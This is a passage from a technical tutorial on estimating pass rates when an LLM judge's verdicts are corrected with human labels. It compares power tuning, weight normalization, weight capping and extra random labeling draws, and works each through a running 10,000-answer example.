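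estimate = average over all items of [ λf + (Y − λf) × ξ / π ]

Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate used so far, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge. The estimate is still right on average for any λ fixed in advance, because λf cancels just as f did.

*PPI++* (2023) introduced λ to deal with poor verdicts. Suppose a judge grades by flipping a coin, and people label exactly 500 answers picked at random. Averaging the human labels alone gives a standard error of 2.05 points. Including the coin flips at λ = 1 raises it to about 3.0 because they add noise but no information. The best λ is 0, which returns the standard error to 2.05.

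When a judge is somewhat useful, the best λ lies between the extremes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this λ for binary verdicts when the items to label are chosen at random. If verdicts far outnumber labels, it is close to the covariance of verdict and label divided by the variance of the verdicts. For the judge in the running example, with 900 wrong passes and 100 wrong fails, the best λ is 0.84, and using it reduces the standard error only from 1.41 to 1.38 points.

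With unequal labeling probabilities, λ also has to take account of the weights. For a mean, the formula that Gligorić and colleagues use comes to

λ = E[ Y × f × (1/π − 1) ] / E[ f² × (1/π − 1) ]

With pass-or-fail grades, the adjusted estimate is the share of the judge's passes that people would confirm. It gives more weight to answers that people were less likely to label.

### What the guarantee compares

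Gligorić and colleagues promise at the start that conclusions will be "no less accurate than if we only relied on human annotations". In their method section, they claim only that, for any given labeling probabilities, the tuned estimate is at least as good as the one with λ = 0. This guarantees the first claim only if the λ = 0 estimate is as good as an ordinary human-only estimate. That is true in *PPI++*, where people label a random sample and λ = 0 gives the plain average of their labels, but under confidence-based labeling the λ = 0 estimate may be far worse.

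In the 10,000-answer example, the judge was wrong on 5% of the 9,000 answers it graded with 99% confidence. If the true pass rate is 70% at both confidence levels, using λ = 0 and the linear rule's probabilities gives a standard error of about 7.8 points, compared with 2.05 for 500 labels drawn at random. The error is this large because about 92 labels have to represent 9,000 answers, so each pass among them counts as 98 passes. Doing better than λ = 0 is therefore a weak safeguard, since the estimate could still be much less precise than one from random labels.

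Using the best λ doesn't help much either. If the judge's errors split evenly between wrong passes and wrong fails, the best λ is 0.96, which reduces the sampling term by about 2%, from 4.51 to 4.43, and the standard error from 2.15 to 2.13 points. Even if all 450 confident errors were wrong passes, the sampling term would fall by only about 7%.

The same λ applies to every verdict. Lowering it to 0.9 would reduce the squared error on each of the 225 confident wrong passes from 1 to 0.81, or by about 43 in total. But it would also add a squared error of 0.01 on each of the 6,075 confident passes that were right, or about 61 in total. All of these answers have the same large weight, so the variance would increase.

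Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they warn about poorly chosen probabilities. They also say, correctly, that power tuning keeps the judge's verdicts from hurting the estimate, whatever the probabilities. Their method section goes too far only in saying that miscalibrated confidence can't hurt it either, since confidence also determines which items people label. Ma and Candès say more carefully that power tuning minimizes variance for a fixed labeling policy. The guarantee in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* of doing no worse than uniform labeling depends on choosing π before the draw, so it doesn't help once people have supplied the labels.

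Skalnes and Oberst (2026), in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference*, give a real-data case in which bad probabilities made selective labeling worse than uniform labeling. They distorted a model's predictions for the Pew survey so that it put approval of Trump's messaging at 65% when the true figure was 30%, then used the same model to choose whom to label. After the usual correction, the typical error was 86% higher than with uniform labeling and the same distorted predictions. The same distortion did less damage to the Biden predictions, where selective labeling still did 11% better than uniform labeling.

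Skalnes and Oberst mainly address another source of noise, the random number of labels. If the plan is for 500 labels and people happen to supply 520, the weighted total tends to be too large. This is why λ = 0 can be less accurate than a plain average even when every π is equal. With independent draws at 5%, its standard error is 3.7 points, compared with 2.05 for the plain average. They fix the number of labels in advance while keeping each item's π, and prove that in large samples this never increases the variance. Fixing the number cut the error by 13% in the Trump test, and the 86% figure already includes that reduction. In the 10,000-answer example it would change almost nothing, because using the judge's verdicts already removes most of that noise.

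### Dividing by the sum of the weights

Each label's weight is the number of answers it stands for, so the weights should add up to about 10,000. In any one draw they may add up to much more or less. Normalizing means dividing the weighted corrections by the actual sum of the weights instead of by the number of items:

estimate = average of f + [ sum of (Y − f) × ξ / π ] / [ sum of ξ / π ]

*Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (Khan and Ugander, 2021) shows the benefit of normalizing with a small example similar to Basu's elephants. Ten items all have the value 1. The first has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being sampled, and the others each have a 50% chance. If the sample contains four of the others, the ordinary estimate of the average is 0.8. If it also contains the first item, the estimate jumps to about 10,000. The normalized estimate is 1 in both cases, because each sampled item's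 weight, however large, appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

In the 10,000-answer example, normalizing reduces the standard error of the λ = 0 estimate from 7.8 to 4.3 points, which is still twice that of a random sample. The gain is much smaller once the estimate uses the judge's verdicts. In the variance formula, normalizing replaces each item's error with its distance from the average error. If wrong passes and wrong fails balance, the average is zero and the standard error stays the same. If all 450 confident errors are wrong passes, it falls from 2.15 to 2.10 points. Normalizing also introduces a bias, because the estimate now divides one random quantity by another, but here the bias is less than a hundredth of a point.

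Normalizing can also make the estimate much less accurate. Suppose the judge in the running example grades 2,000 answers with 50% confidence, getting 1,000 of them wrong, and grades the other 8,000 correctly with 99.99% confidence. In about two-thirds of runs, people label none of the 8,000, so the weights add up to roughly 2,000 instead of 10,000. The ordinary correction is then −800 / 10,000, or −8 points, which lowers the pass rate from 78% to the correct 70%. The normalized correction is −800 / 2,000, or −40 points, which lowers it to 38%.

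This happens because normalizing treats the unlabeled answers as if they had the same average error as the labeled ones. Confidence-based labeling is supposed to find the answers where errors are more common, so this assumption becomes less accurate as the labeling works better. Khan and Ugander also conclude from their variance formula that the best estimate normalizes less when items with larger values are more likely to be sampled. They derive an estimator that chooses the amount of normalization from the data. In large samples, its variance is no higher than with full normalization or none, provided that every sampling probability stays above a fixed minimum.

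Power tuning and normalizing both use a control variate, a random quantity with a known average that cancels some of the noise in an estimate. Power tuning uses the weighted average of the judge's verdicts on the labeled items. Zhao (2026) explains in *Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* that normalizing uses the sum of the weights. Zhao also derives better control variates, and shows that deciding how strongly to apply one with the same labels used for the estimate adds a small bias.

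A control variate can cancel only noise it is correlated with. An evaluator can see that the sample contains too many answers, or too many judge passes, and adjust for that. But most of the variance here comes from how many confident errors people happened to label, four or six for example, and the evaluator can't tell that from either count.

### Capping the weights

Capping lowers every weight above some limit to that limit, but it leaves part of the judge's error uncorrected.

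In the 10,000-answer example, people can expect to label 4.6 of the 450 confident errors. At the full weight of 98, those labels remove all 450 errors on average. With a cap of 20, the weight every label would have under uniform labeling, they remove only about 92. The other 358 stay in the estimate, just as if the evaluator had accepted those verdicts without checking. In general, a cap of M leaves a bias of

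(1 − M × π) × (capped answers wrongly passed − capped answers wrongly failed) / (all items)

with each capped answer's π below 1/M. The table assumes that all 450 confident errors are wrong passes and that the errors on the doubtful answers cancel out. The last column combines bias and noise (the square root of the average squared error).

| Largest weight allowed | Bias | Standard error | Typical total error |
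|---|---|---|---|
| 98 (no cap) | 0 | 2.15 points | 2.15 points |
| 80 | 0.8 points | 1.8 points | 2.0 points |
| 50 | 2.2 points | 1.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 3.6 points | 0.65 points | 3.6 points |

The best cap is close to 80, but it helps only a little. Uniform labeling would have given a standard error of 1.35 points. A cap of 20 gives the narrowest confidence interval in the table, but that interval almost never contains the true pass rate.

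If the confident errors were evenly split between wrong passes and wrong fails, the same cap would cause no bias and would cut the standard error to about 0.7 points. An evaluator therefore needs to know the judge's net confident error to choose a cap well, but four or five labeled errors are too few to estimate it. Anyone who caps the weights should also report the uncapped estimate, since a large gap between the two estimates means the result depends on a few heavily weighted labels.

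### Buying random labels among the confident answers

The more reliable fix is to label more of the answers that were undersampled in the first draw. Suppose the evaluator draws a second sample from the 9,000 answers that the judge rated with confidence, and each has a 1 in 30 chance of selection. This selects about 300 answers, and any that were already labeled in the first draw don't need new labels.

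If the evaluator planned both draws before seeing any labels, the simplest method is to treat them as one. An answer with probabilities π₁ and π₂ in two independent draws has a combined labeling probability of

π = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂)

A confident answer's chance of being labeled in at least one of the two draws is 1 − 0.9898 × 0.9667, or 4.3%, so its weight falls from 98 to 23. The standard error drops from 2.15 to 1.12 points. Choosing all 800 answers uniformly from the start would have given 1.09 points, so the second draw removes nearly all of the extra error.

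The evaluator can also estimate the correction for the confident answers separately from each draw and take a weighted average. Each draw's weight should be proportional to π / (1 − π), where π is its labeling probability. This gives 23% to the first draw and 77% to the second. The weights depend only on the labeling probabilities, so the evaluator can't choose them to favor the draw with the preferred result. The standard error is 1.13 points, almost the same as with the combined probability.

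If the evaluator orders the second draw because of what the first one showed, the combined probability above no longer applies. As in the sequential method of Zrnic and Candès, the second draw's correction is right on average whatever the first draw found, provided that the evaluator fixes the second draw's probabilities beforehand. The first draw's correction is no longer guaranteed to be right on average.

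In the earlier example, the judge was 99.9% confident on 9,000 answers but wrongly passed 90 of them. About 90% of first draws include none of those 90 errors, and the estimates from those draws average 70.9% instead of the correct 70%. If the evaluator responds by buying 300 random labels, the correction for the confident answers should come from the new labels alone, because including the old ones would bring back part of the 0.9-point error.

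Even this leaves a bias if the evaluator buys the extra labels only when the first draw finds no confident errors. The second draw then corrects the estimates that were too high but leaves unchanged those that were too low, typically around 63%, so the average over many evaluations would be about 69.2%. Always buying the second draw, and using only its labels for the confident answers, removes this bias and reduces the standard error from 2.8 points to about 0.7. The evaluator can decide to do this before any labeling, because they can tell from the judge's confidence scores that only 11 of the first 500 labels will fall on those 9,000 answers.
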